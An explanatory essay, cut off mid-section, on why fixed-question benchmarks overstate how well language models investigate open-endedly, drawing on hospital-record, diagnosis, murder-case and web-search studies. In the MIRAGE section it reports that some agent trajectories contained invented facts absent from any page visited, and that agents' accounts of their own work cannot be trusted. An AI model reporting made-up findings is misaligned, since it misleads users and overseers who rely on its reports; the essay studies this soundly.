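# Why fixed-question benchmarks fail to measure open-ended investigation by language models

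## What is open-ended investigation, and how are language models usually tested?

Open-ended investigation means finding something worth knowing in a body of material without being given a question. A hospital analyst who is asked "What was this patient's potassium on day 3?" can look up the number in the laboratory table. A colleague who is given only a patient number and access to the hospital's database has to decide what in the record deserves attention and when the work is complete. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now handle simple lookups and, increasingly, whole investigations. Most tests of these models still resemble the potassium question.

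### The steps of an investigation

In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) put language models in the position of the colleague with the patient number. One of the databases they used was MIMIC-IV, which contains de-identified records from emergency and intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Each model received a patient's number, a brief description of the tables and general instructions for working with data.

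In one published run, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 began by listing the 27 tables and looking up the patient, a man of 74. Dozens of queries later, it was examining his atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. It noted no earlier transient ischaemic attack (a brief, stroke-like episode) in the record and turned to his other risk factors. A query found high blood pressure in all 18 of his hospital admissions, diabetes in 17, heart failure in 15 and vascular disease in 9. Although nobody had asked about strokes, the model concluded that the risk of one was high enough to consider anticoagulant drugs. After a dozen more interactions with the database, it wrote its report.

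The run follows steps that a human analyst would recognise. The investigator chooses where to look, forms a question about what is there and tests it against the data. The result often changes the question, as when the model found no earlier attack and looked for other signs of risk instead. These steps repeat many times and in no strict order, because an odd value in one table can make the investigator return to another that had seemed useless. When the investigator judges that further searching will not be worth the effort, it stops and reports its findings.

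Investigative agency is the ability to choose what to look into, pursue it and decide when to stop, without being given the question. Writing the report is a separate skill, and a model can investigate well but report poorly. Liu and colleagues found runs in which a model discovered key points during its search and then left them out of its final summary.

*Hunt Instead of Wait* distinguishes *executional intelligence*, which is how well an agent carries out a given task, from *investigatory intelligence*, which is whether it can decide for itself what is worth investigating. The paper's lay summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning describes the second ability as "deciding what questions are worth asking". The two are hard to separate in practice. A model that has thought of a good question about stroke risk must still write a working database query to answer it.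 If the query fails, an observer who sees only the report cannot tell which ability was missing.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, which mainly proposes criteria for calling an agent curious, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) describe a traditional division of scientific research into answering given questions and coming up with good ones. They think the developers of language-model agents have concentrated on answering questions.

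### How a benchmark works

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. Each entry in the dataset is called an item. In a fixed-question benchmark, an item contains a question, sometimes with a little context, and a reference answer that the model does not see.

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,931 such items built from MIMIC-IV records. One question is when a patient's respiratory rate first measured below 23 "today". The context gives the current time as 23:59 on 31 December 2133 (the database shifts its dates to protect patients), and the reference answer is 02:00 that morning. An item in *MedAgentBench* (2025), a request for the patient's most recent magnesium level within the last 24 hours, is even closer to the potassium request. Its prompt also requires the reply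 to be a single number in milligrams per decilitre, or −1 if the record holds no measurement from that period.

The usual score is accuracy, the share of items on which the reply agrees with the reference answer. For N items with reference answers yᵢ and replies ŷᵢ,

accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ),

where the term inside the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Fixed questions can be difficult. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of questions about MIMIC-IV, a database of more than 500 million records on 365,000 patients. One question in each pair has an answer in the records. The other differs in a single condition that the records do not support, and the correct response is a null answer backed by evidence from the database. In one of these unanswerable questions, the model must find the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium first exceeded 6.0 mmol/L.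 A careless model reports ten units at 09:00, although the high potassium result came at 10:00 and no insulin followed it. Across proprietary and large open-weight models, average success fell from 62.2% on the answerable questions to 37.9% on the unanswerable ones. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of those models, dropped from 83.4% to 58.4%. But the insulin question tests careful execution, because its writer had already decided that insulin, potassium and the order of events were the things to examine.

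A model cannot answer such questions by reading the whole record. Lee and colleagues calculated that an average patient's file, in the data format they used, contains about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), more than even the larger models could take in at once. The model therefore works as an agent, in a loop. It reasons in text about what it needs, calls a tool such as a database query or Python code, and reads the result, which becomes part of the input for the next round. The loop ends when the model answers.

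A model's scaffold, or harness, is the program around it that supplies instructions and tools and passes the results back. A trajectory is the full record of reasoning, tool calls and results in one attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from January 2026, states that an agent's score measures the model and the scaffold together. For this reason, Liu and colleagues kept their scaffold minimal, giving their models Python and SQL, the standard language for querying databases, but no modules for planning or memory.

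Tool use does not show that a task is open-ended. An agent goes through the same loop whether it starts from a question about magnesium or from only a patient number, and a benchmark can require dozens of tool calls without letting the agent choose what to look for.

Marking varies more than the loop does. In the simplest method, exact match, a program accepts a reply only if it is identical to the reference answer. This takes little computation and is repeatable, but it rejects correct replies that arrive in an unexpected form. Agents that answer in sentences need marking that allows for different wording, so researchers often use another language model to do it. A model that only decides whether an output supports a stated fact is an LLM checker. Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini in much this way, to compare replies with reference answers, and its verdicts agreed with human judgement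 on 97% of a sample of 500.

An LLM judge grades the output on qualities such as coherence or completeness, and may have no reference answer to compare it with. Anthropic advises teams to calibrate LLM judges of research work frequently against human experts. But even experts may disagree about whether a piece of research is comprehensive.

### Construct validity

Even when researchers mark the items carefully, they still have to show that the score measures what they think it does. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things they could not observe directly, such as personality.

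Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, a task that stands in for that phenomenon, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is exact match. They judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics questions, but are more reserved about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

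*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes criteria from constructs. A criterion is something testers can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook questions in linear algebra. A construct, such as mathematical reasoning, is an abstraction they can approach only through proxies. In these terms, accuracy on lookup questions about hospital records is a criterion, and investigative agency is a construct. Even if the questions and marking were flawless, anyone who inferred investigative agency from that accuracy would still need to justify the inference.

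Benchmark designers often leave that argument out. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence for their benchmark's construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Exact match was the most common scoring method, used at least in part by 81.3% of the benchmarks and alone by 40.7%, while 17.1% used a language model as a judge for at least some of the scoring. These figures are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). The sample also ends before MedAgentBench and the later hospital benchmarks appeared.

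Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If benchmarks measure what their designers say, two tests of reasoning should rank the models similarly, and a test of reasoning should agree less with a test of knowledge. Among capability benchmarks, rankings often agreed as strongly between tests of different abilities as between tests of the same ability. In some cases, benchmarks with a common format, such as multiple choice, agreed more than benchmarks for the same ability did. The accuracy score from BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other tests of bias. All of these were single-turn tasks, in which the model replies once, so the study did not directly measure agent benchmarks. It does give reason to doubt that a benchmark measures the ability it is named for, and to suspect that the question-and-answer format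 itself affects which models score well.

Accurate testing matters more as people give agents less specific work. Amayuelas and colleagues describe a move from agents that complete tasks to agents that must work out what a successful task would be, and they cite The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve as systems whose developers present the goal as open-ended exploration. People judge how autonomous such agents are largely from test results, and Desai and colleagues note that benchmark scores already shape adoption, research priorities and the wider account of AI progress. Organisations may hand over research that an agent cannot direct if the scores overstate its investigative agency, and people will be slow to notice how much it does unprompted if the scores understate it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, recommends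 automated benchmarks as a common instrument, particularly where time or expertise is short, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective of evaluation.

### Objections to the existing tests

Liu and colleagues, who were making the case for a benchmark of their own called DDR-Bench, raise three objections to the way researchers had evaluated data exploration and report writing:

- Benchmarks built from constructed questions and answers assess correctness, and so fail to capture the more complex relationships among data, reports and insights.
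- Supposedly open tasks embed research objectives in detailed prompts, which prevents a proper assessment of whether the model can set its own.
- Evaluators depend on subjective scores for whole reports or on indirect factual checks, such as whether the code ran, and neither directly examines whether the reported insights are faithful to the data.

These objections partly conflict with sound advice about ordinary tests. Anthropic tells engineers that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. It gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks. If a task requires a script without specifying where to save it, and the grader looks in one particular place, an agent can fail through no fault of its own. A test of investigation can follow this advice only partly, because a description that listed everything the grader checks would also give the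 model the questions it has to find.

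## What does a fixed question do for the model that an investigator must do alone?

A fixed question specifies what to look for, which an investigator must work out alone. Liu and colleagues wanted models to find facts in hospital records, including an operation to remove a patient's left ovary and fallopian tube. As a question, this becomes "Was a laparoscopic left salpingo-oophorectomy performed?" A model that has only the patient's number has no reason to look for this operation until something in the record points to it. With the question, the model can skip the laboratory results and most of the other tables, because they have little bearing on whether an operation took place. The answer has to be yes or no, and the model can stop when it finds the entry.

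Without a question, the model has to settle all of this itself. Liu and colleagues instruct the model to finish only when it is "absolutely certain that no more information can be gathered". It must therefore make a judgement about the whole record, including tables it has not opened, without being told what a finished report would contain.

Some questions leave more of the work to the model. In *LakeQA* (2026), models receive a question about public government documents but not the documents that hold the evidence. Seven frontier models failed mainly because they did not find and open the right documents. The agents in *DataClawBench* (2026) had to find the relevant financial data themselves, and the best of the eight, running on Claude Opus 4.6, answered 63.4% of the questions correctly. Even in these benchmarks, the model knows what it is looking for and that it is done once it has an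 answer.

### A simple model

Let p be the chance that an agent looks into a matter without being asked, and r the chance that it gets the matter right when asked. A fixed question sets p to 1, so the score measures only r. In an open investigation the agent must do both, so its chance of reporting the matter correctly is p × r.

The two scores can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose a database holds 100 facts worth finding. Agent A gets 90 of them right when asked (r = 0.9) but would look into only 30 on its own (p = 0.3), so it finds 100 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 27 facts in an open investigation. Agent B gets only 60 right when asked (r = 0.6) but would look into 70 (p = 0.7), so it finds 42. A leads by 30 points on the fixed questions but finds 15 fewer facts in the open investigation. The order reverses whenever the ratio of B's p to A's (here about 2.3) is larger than the ratio of A's r to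 B's (here 1.5).

These numbers are invented, and they treat every fact alike. In practice p and r differ from one fact to the next, and the open score is the average of their products:

open score = (1/N) Σ pᵢrᵢ = p̄ × r̄ + cov(p, r),

where p̄ and r̄ are the averages and the last term is the covariance, which is positive if the agent tends to look into the matters it handles well. An agent with r = 0.9 on half the facts and 0.1 on the rest averages 0.5. If it looks into all of the first half and none of the second, it scores 0.45, not the 0.25 that the two averages would suggest.

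The model also assumes that an agent handles a matter equally well whether somebody asked about it or the agent thought of it, and that an agent is never right about something it did not examine. If both hold, the open score cannot exceed the score with questions, because p is at most 1.

### The same facts, with and without questions

Liu and colleagues tested this reasoning most directly, by running Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, an open-weight model, with and without questions. In the open runs, the model received no question, and they checked its findings against a hidden list of facts. In the other runs, they turned each fact into an explicit question. The databases were the hospital records, the financial statements of US companies, and data from phones and wearable sensors. From the phone and sensor data, the model had to infer how people's mental and social wellbeing had changed.

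| Data | Facts | No question | A query for each fact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 774 | 16.80% | 27.13% | 0.62 |
| Company filings | 849 | 45.58% | 70.55% | 0.65 |
| Wearable sensors | 435 | 35.40% | 31.95% | 1.11 |

The queries yielded about 80 more facts about hospitals and 212 more about companies. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model performs markedly better with clear objectives, and that finding its own goals is harder. They also take the gains as evidence that the open tasks are solvable and not artificial.

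If the simple model held exactly, the ratio in the last column would estimate p. For the company filings, this plausibly describes a language model that answers well when asked but overlooks about a third of what it could have found. The hospital records fit the paper's interpretation less well. The language model failed on 73% of the facts even when it was given a query for each one. An r of 0.27 and a p of 0.62 would mean that it lost more through poor execution than through failing to look.

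The estimate of p is also unstable because it depends on how the model writes up its findings as well as how it looks for them. The open scores in the table count the short notes that the model wrote after each step. When Liu and colleagues counted only the model's final report, the scores were 20.80%, 31.10% and 32.87%, which would change p to 0.77 for the hospital records and 0.44 for the filings.

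Separate queries change more than p. A patient with ten listed facts becomes ten directed tasks instead of one open investigation, so some of the gain may come from extra effort on each fact. The wording of the queries can also help. In the sample list that contains the ovary operation, four of the ten questions ask whether a particular procedure took place, and the answer to all four is yes. A model that always answered yes would get those right without opening the database. Both effects would make the queries look more useful than a bare pointer to the right subject.

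The fall on the sensor data contradicts the simple model, because it implies a p above 1. But the questions there have only three possible answers (the person got better, got worse or stayed about the same), so guessing would score about 33%. With 435 items, chance alone would often move that score by four points in either direction. Both of Qwen's scores lie inside that range, and they differ by 15 items. A fuller model would add a chance g of being right without having looked, making the open score p × r + (1 − p) × g. When r is no better than g, p has no effect, and a question cannot help. That is probably what happened here, although some models can do better than guessing, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 40% on the same items without questions.

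The comparison supports the claim that giving a model the question can help it a lot, at least on two kinds of data. It cannot show that rankings reverse, since that would require testing at least two models both ways. The paper's analysis of failures also does not settle how much of the loss comes from p. The researchers examined 206 missed facts from all their models and traced 58% to insufficient exploration. That category includes runs in which the model never opened the right table, but also runs in which it found the relevant data and did not investigate further. The latter failures belong at least partly to r.

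### Questions that arrive with the evidence

A typical medical exam question also gives the model a vignette, a paragraph that sets out the patient's symptoms, history and test results and ends by asking for the diagnosis. Someone has already questioned the patient, ordered the tests and left out what did not matter, so the model doesn't have to. In an account published by Harvard Medical School, the researcher Shreya Johri said that testing models this way "assumes that all relevant information is presented clearly and concisely".

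Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested how well models diagnose patients when they have to ask for the facts of a case in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*. Their test, CRAFT-MD, turned 2,000 vignettes from 12 medical specialties into conversations. One language model played the patient and answered from the vignette in everyday language. The model under test asked questions until it was ready to give a diagnosis, which a third model graded. With four answer options, GPT-4 scored 82.0% when given the vignettes and 62.7% in conversation.

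A third condition helps explain the loss. The researchers condensed each conversation into a vignette-like paragraph and gave that to the model, which raised GPT-4's score to 66.9%, recovering about 4 of the 19 lost points. With the summary, the model no longer has to piece facts together from scattered replies, but it still lacks anything the patient never revealed. Dermatologists who read a sample of the conversations judged that GPT-4 had gathered a complete history in 71% of them, so some of the remaining 15 points reflect questions it didn't ask. Others may reflect facts that a patient could not have supplied, such as laboratory results.

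The answer options helped GPT-4 even more than the selected facts did. Without the options, its score on the vignettes dropped from 82.0% to 48.6%, and its score in conversation dropped to 26.4%. Part of the drop occurred because some vignettes fitted several diagnoses once the options were removed. But a list of four diseases also indicates what kind of answer is needed and which findings would separate the candidates.

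A later neurosurgery study, *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* (Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes close to measuring p itself. It converted exam questions in the same way and tested GPT-4o. Among the 218 questions without images, 73.1% contained objective findings such as scans or examination results. When the model could talk only to the patient, it requested such findings in about a third of cases or fewer. Its accuracy without answer options was 30.3%, compared with 78.4% on the original vignettes. The researchers then added a second source that held the objective data and told the model how to query it, and accuracy rose to 61.8%. The low rate of requests was therefore partly due to the set-up, which had cast the model as an interviewer, but the result also shows how much a model can gain from being told that a kind of evidence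 is available.

The gap persists in models newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of proprietary and open-weight models on 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, once with the full case and once starting from a one-sentence referral. In the second version, the model had up to 50 turns to question the patient and request examinations or tests. Every model was less accurate in this version. Ravenda and colleagues call this a problem of construct validity, because expert-level scores on complete cases measure reasoning over evidence that somebody else has selected. They identify information gathering as the main bottleneck, and report that weaker models closed much of the gap with the strongest ones when the right questions were asked.

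The main study in Ling's *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 181 cases chosen because they could be solved from the complete file, so a lack of medical knowledge could not explain many of the failures. After making three requests for information of its own choosing, the model diagnosed 33.1% of cases correctly. Ling then showed the model the complete case, without the diagnosis, and had it pick out the most useful facts. Given only the top three, a fresh run of the model was right 73.5% of the time. With twelve instead of three, the gap narrowed to 52.5% against 77.3%.

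Wasted requests account for some of this. A quarter of them repeated something the model already knew, and 16% matched nothing in the file, so three requests produced only about two new facts. But when Ling limited the hindsight selection to the same number of facts, it still led by 63.0% to 33.1%. In 64.6% of cases, six requests did not turn up the fact that the model later ranked as most useful. Replacing free requests with a menu of possible targets did not help either, which suggests that the model's trouble was in judging which target mattered.

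Hindsight is an unfair standard in one respect, because a test can be decisive only because of its result, which no doctor can know before ordering it. Ling therefore treats the hindsight score as an upper reference, not as something a model could achieve in practice. The gap overstates the model's errors of judgement, but it does show that recognising a telling fact on the page is a different ability from seeking it out.

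An agent can also make up for poor judgement by requesting everything. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) guarded against this by tracking the price of each test. They converted 304 difficult cases from the same journal into encounters that begin with two or three sentences about the patient. A "gatekeeper" model has the case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. OpenAI's o3 reached 78.6% accuracy at an average cost of $7,850 per case, and GPT-4o reached 49.3% at $2,745. A group of 21 doctors, all generalists working without search engines or colleagues, averaged 19.9% accuracy at $2,963 per case on the 56 most recent cases.

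Nori and colleagues also built a scaffold, MAI-DxO, in which one model plays a panel of five doctors, including one who tracks the leading hypotheses and one who argues against them. With o3 as the underlying model, one version reached 79.9% accuracy at about $2,400, slightly above o3 alone for less than a third of the price. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered early on that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and the panel reached the right diagnosis for $795.

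It is hard to build such a benchmark without giving away what is relevant. Nori and colleagues first had their gatekeeper reply "Not Available" to requests for medical tests that the patient's doctors had not run. They found that this hinted at which lines of inquiry were irrelevant, so they had the gatekeeper invent plausible results instead. Ravenda and colleagues' system never invents findings and reports unrecorded tests as unavailable, which leaves that hint in place.

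In all of these studies, the researchers supplied the goal. The basic prompt in the sequential test instructs the model to "determine the diagnosis", and every patient in it has a disease to find. The medical results therefore concern p for pieces of evidence within a question. They do not show whether a model would think of the question unprompted, as Claude did when it began to assess a patient's stroke risk.

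### A fixed culprit and a free route

*From Data Querying to Data Investigations* (Wenz, Chen and Binnig, 2026) presents fictional murder cases that fall between a fixed question and an open investigation. Its 50 databases contain clues, suspects and witnesses, some of them unreliable. The agent must identify the murderer, or sometimes several murderers, and support the accusation with evidence. The answer is fixed, but the agent decides whom to investigate, in what order and for how long.

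Wenz and colleagues compared two general-purpose agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, with their own system, D². In D², one agent proposes suspects, others collect evidence for and against each one, and another delivers a verdict. All three systems ran on Claude Sonnet 5 with the same instructions and database access. The researchers scored correctness by whether each system named the right people, with penalties for false accusations and missed murderers. They scored completeness by how fully it examined the possible suspects.

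Correctness was nearly equal, at 95.26% for D², 94.64% for OpenClaw and 93.37% for Claude Code. Completeness was 76.02% for D² and about 32% for the other two, which tended to stop once they found a plausible culprit. A benchmark that scored only the murderer's name would have missed almost all of this difference.

Whether the difference matters depends on what the investigation is for. A detective who has conclusive evidence against one person may be right not to examine the other suspects. Even on the hardest cases, D²'s extra thoroughness did not give it a higher correctness score than OpenClaw (84.15% against 84.34%). The general-purpose agents sensibly stopped once they had answered the question. Stopping at one answer becomes a weakness when no question determines when the work is finished, or when several answers may be useful, as in Wenz and colleagues' example of choosing a treatment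 for older Covid-19 patients.

The result also suggests that p depends on the scaffold as well as the model. The model was the same throughout, so the difference in breadth came from the scaffold. When the researchers gave all the roles in D² to a single agent but kept the shared board where the system records hypotheses and evidence, completeness fell to 22.59% and correctness to 86.63%.

### How far answering goes

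Answering questions is a necessary part of investigating. Since p cannot exceed 1, r sets a ceiling on the open score, apart from lucky guesses. A model that cannot work out when a patient first received insulin after a high potassium result when asked will not manage it when it thinks of the question itself. Qwen's 27% on the hospital queries therefore points to poor open investigations, whatever its p. Fixed questions can rule a model out, and they can help locate the fault when an open investigation fails.

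We can infer much less from a high score. With an r of 0.9, the open score could be anything from 0 to 0.9. As models get better at answering, r separates them less. Two models with r values of 0.95 and 0.97, and p values of 0.4 and 0.6, score almost the same on fixed questions but 0.38 and 0.58 when the questions aren't provided.

The reply would be stronger if p and r rose together, and there are reasons to expect that they sometimes do. Knowing which finding distinguishes two diseases helps a doctor both order a test and interpret it. Nori and colleagues found something similar: the more capable reasoning models considered more possible diagnoses and ordered more tests to distinguish them, while weaker models saved money by never ordering the test that would have settled the diagnosis.

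Other results also show that models' answers do not always reflect how well they investigate. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) cites a medical benchmark called EviMed, on which models that reasoned well did not necessarily collect evidence effectively. In the simulated psychiatric interviews of *DIPSY* (2026), models with similar diagnostic accuracy differed substantially in the follow-up questions they chose and in when they stopped. On the harder tasks in DataClawBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked sixth on final answers but second on progress towards them, so wrong answers can hide good searching even when the questions are fixed.

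The ceiling also applies only to what the questions cover, so a model's accuracy on questions about magnesium levels doesn't limit its chance of noticing a dangerous drug combination. And r is evidence about investigation only if the model got its answers by looking at the data rather than recalling them from training.

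## Can a model answer correctly without investigating?

A model can often answer from memory, even on benchmarks designed to require a search. BrowseComp, a widely used test of web-browsing agents, contains 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to verify but hard to find. *FALCA* (2026), a paper on training search agents, describes the work as rewording queries, combining evidence from several pages and eliminating candidates that meet only some of the conditions. One BrowseComp question asks for a place of learning that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003, among other clues. An agent that recognises the place from the description and runs a search or two to confirm the name receives the same mark as one that finds it by working through the clues.

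### Three diagnostics

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports three experiments that try to tell these two kinds of success apart. In the first, six recent models had no tools and four attempts at each question. MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, produced the correct answer at least once for 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions. Across the six models and four benchmarks, the closed-book figure ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. Accepting any of four attempts is generous, since a user who receives four different answers does not know which one is right, but none of these answers can have come from a search.

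The closed-book scores also change how the ordinary scores look. With search, MiniMax M2.5 reached 73.0% on BrowseComp and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 69.8%, but MiniMax had started from 44.5% and DeepSeek from 20.4%. Let m be the share of questions that a model can answer from memory, and s the share of the rest that it solves by searching. If searching never costs the model an answer it already had,

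score with search = m + (1 − m) × s.

This gives an s of about 0.51 for MiniMax and 0.62 for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek was probably better at searching despite its lower score. The estimate is rough because the questions MiniMax could not answer from memory may have been harder than the ones DeepSeek could not.

The second experiment used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the test with a fixed library of documents. The researchers removed every document that supported a correct answer, so the agents could search only irrelevant and misleading ones. Every model did worse with this search tool than with none. Average success fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2% with the tool, and MiniMax fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. *LiveBrowseComp* takes this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and that fruitless searching leads them to abandon correct ones.

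The difference in instructions may also explain the fall. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best educated guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation. A model that suspected the right answer but found no support for it may have withheld it, as a careful investigator might. The experiment does not show how much of the fall came from withheld guesses and how much from agents that followed a misleading document.

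In the third experiment, the researchers traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information that the model had introduced in its own reasoning rather than retrieved. The share rose above 60% in later rounds. When a search returned evidence for the correct answer, the four models with published figures used it only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds.

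### Memory without contamination

Researchers usually discuss this problem as data contamination, in which a test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. BrowseComp has this problem. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that answers to the benchmark have leaked into public data.

An agent can also come across the answers during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this mostly with medical benchmarks and an open agent called Tongyi Deep Research. For nearly a quarter of the questions they used from MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the agent retrieved a page that gave away the answer. In one run on another medical benchmark, it found the answer on a study-help website and abandoned its earlier reasoning. The researchers estimate that such leaks raise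 scores by up to 4%.

Test designers can respond to leaks by deleting copies from the training data or blocking the websites. *LiveBrowseComp* argues that models would still rely on memory. A model trained on many texts about universities may identify the institution from the clues without having seen the question. Checking the training data for the question's text would find nothing to remove, because the model has learned only ordinary facts. Newer models also tend to have learned more of these facts, so a fixed set of questions requires less searching over time. The closed-book scores cannot show how much of the 44.5% came from leaked answers and how much from general knowledge, but neither source requires an investigation.

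### Questions too recent to remember

The proposed remedy is to ask about things the models cannot have learned. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions, each depending on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The question writers started from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, with the best-known events filtered out. Other people then looked for older pages with the same facts, and the team dropped a question if those pages could replace all the recent ones. The team also dropped a question if any of three other testers solved it within 30 minutes.

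In one example, the task is to name an art film made by two production companies, one of them named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

No model reached 2% on these questions closed-book. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, but its individual scores show drops from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0. A separate group of people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, which suggests that the new questions are not inherently harder. Some of the drop could still come from the agents' shared search service, if it covered recent and obscure pages poorly.

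The models' scores also look better when compared with the human searchers' scores. Every model beat the humans by more than 20 points on BrowseComp. On the recent questions, the models scored between 3 points below the humans and 12 points above them. Memory may therefore account for much of the models' lead on BrowseComp, but they could still search about as well as people.

The order of the models also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth, and GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance, a stronger claim than its figures support. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new test was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. That difference is modest with only 11 models, and the order stayed mostly the same.

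*EvoBrowseComp* reports similar results on questions that language models wrote from web pages, whose answers depend on facts from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 46.2% of the English questions with tools and 9.0% without them. Because these facts will become dated, Wang and colleagues plan to replace questions every year. They also acknowledge that they cannot easily distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, because they mark only final answers.

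Fresh questions prevent the model from answering from memory, but they still specify what to look for. In the simple model above, they measure r more cleanly, but p stays fixed at 1.

### Right decisions with poor reasons

*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque et al., 2026) tested agents that knew what they had to decide but not which evidence mattered. In one task, an agent working for an online shop receives a ticket from a customer who wants a $176.10 refund for an order that he says never arrived. The ticket ends with "Please review and process this request." The agent must choose a verdict, such as approving the refund, denying it or asking for evidence. In many of the tasks, the information the agent sees first points to the wrong verdict, and the decisive facts are in an order history or an internal log that nobody has mentioned.

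The benchmark, called MIRAGE, has 750 such tasks set in an online shop, a Reddit-style forum and Wikipedia. Sakib and colleagues ran eight models on a sample of 115 and gave each run three scores:

- **Investigation** is the share of the required pages that the agent visited.
- **Reasoning** is an LLM judge's grade, from 0 to 1, for how well the agent's stated reasons match the known facts of the case.
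- **Decision** is 1 for the best verdict, 0.8 for an acceptable alternative and 0 for anything else.

The table gives the averages without hints, as percentages, and the change in percentage points when the researchers added hints about where to look.

| Setting | Investigation | Reasoning | Decision | Investigation with hints | Decision with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 29.7 | 37.1 | 53.9 | +3.2 | 0.0 |
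| Online shop | 37.7 | 31.2 | 41.2 | +16.0 | +11.4 |
| Forum | 48.7 | 26.2 | 64.9 | +9.0 | +7.9 |

Sakib and colleagues report that the decision score exceeded the reasoning score in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and setting, but their published scores show this in 21. On the forum, Qwen-3 235B scored 76.7% for decisions and 30.3% for reasoning. The comparison is loose because the two scores measure different things on different scales. An agent can also pick a correct verdict from a short list by chance, and it gets most of the credit for a near miss.

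Individual groups of tasks provide better evidence. In one group, agents had to check a claim against a picture that contradicted it, but they worked only from the text of the pages. Their reasoning score was only 1.5%, but their decision score was 64.2%. They apparently judged from surface cues, which often happened to suggest the right answer. Such cues almost never worked when three accounts were working together to slant a Wikipedia article, a pattern that no single page reveals, and the decision score on those tasks was 10.2%.

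The Wikipedia investigation score overstates how much the agents investigated. The article under review opens automatically and counts as one of the three or four required pages, so an agent that opens no other page still scores between 25% and 33%. The average score was 29.7%, which means most agents barely went beyond the first page, yet they earned more than half of the credit for decisions.

The hints told agents where to look, for instance by adding "by checking the referenced user's actual comments" to the request. They helped considerably in the shop and the forum, so the agents could reach much of the evidence but had not looked for it without a hint. The gains in investigation are somewhat inflated because they use the better result from two kinds of hint. On Wikipedia, hints did not improve the average decision, and five of the eight models got worse. Sakib and colleagues suggest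 that the hints exposed contradictions that the models failed to resolve, but they did not test this directly. The samples are also small, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 10.9 points on Wikipedia amounts to about four tasks out of 35.

Determining whether an agent investigated requires reading its trajectory, because the agent's own account of its work is not sufficient evidence. Of 2,424 trajectories, 12.6% contained invented facts, such as figures that did not appear on any page the agent had visited.

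### Scoring the steps

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, offer a systematic way to do this. Three experts labelled the steps in 190 search-agent trajectories, more than 1,800 in total. After each search, they recorded whether the evidence so far was clear (C = 1, otherwise 0) and whether it was sufficient to answer the question (Q = 1, otherwise 0). The evidence state, E = C + Q, runs from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). The paper bases three measures on these labels.

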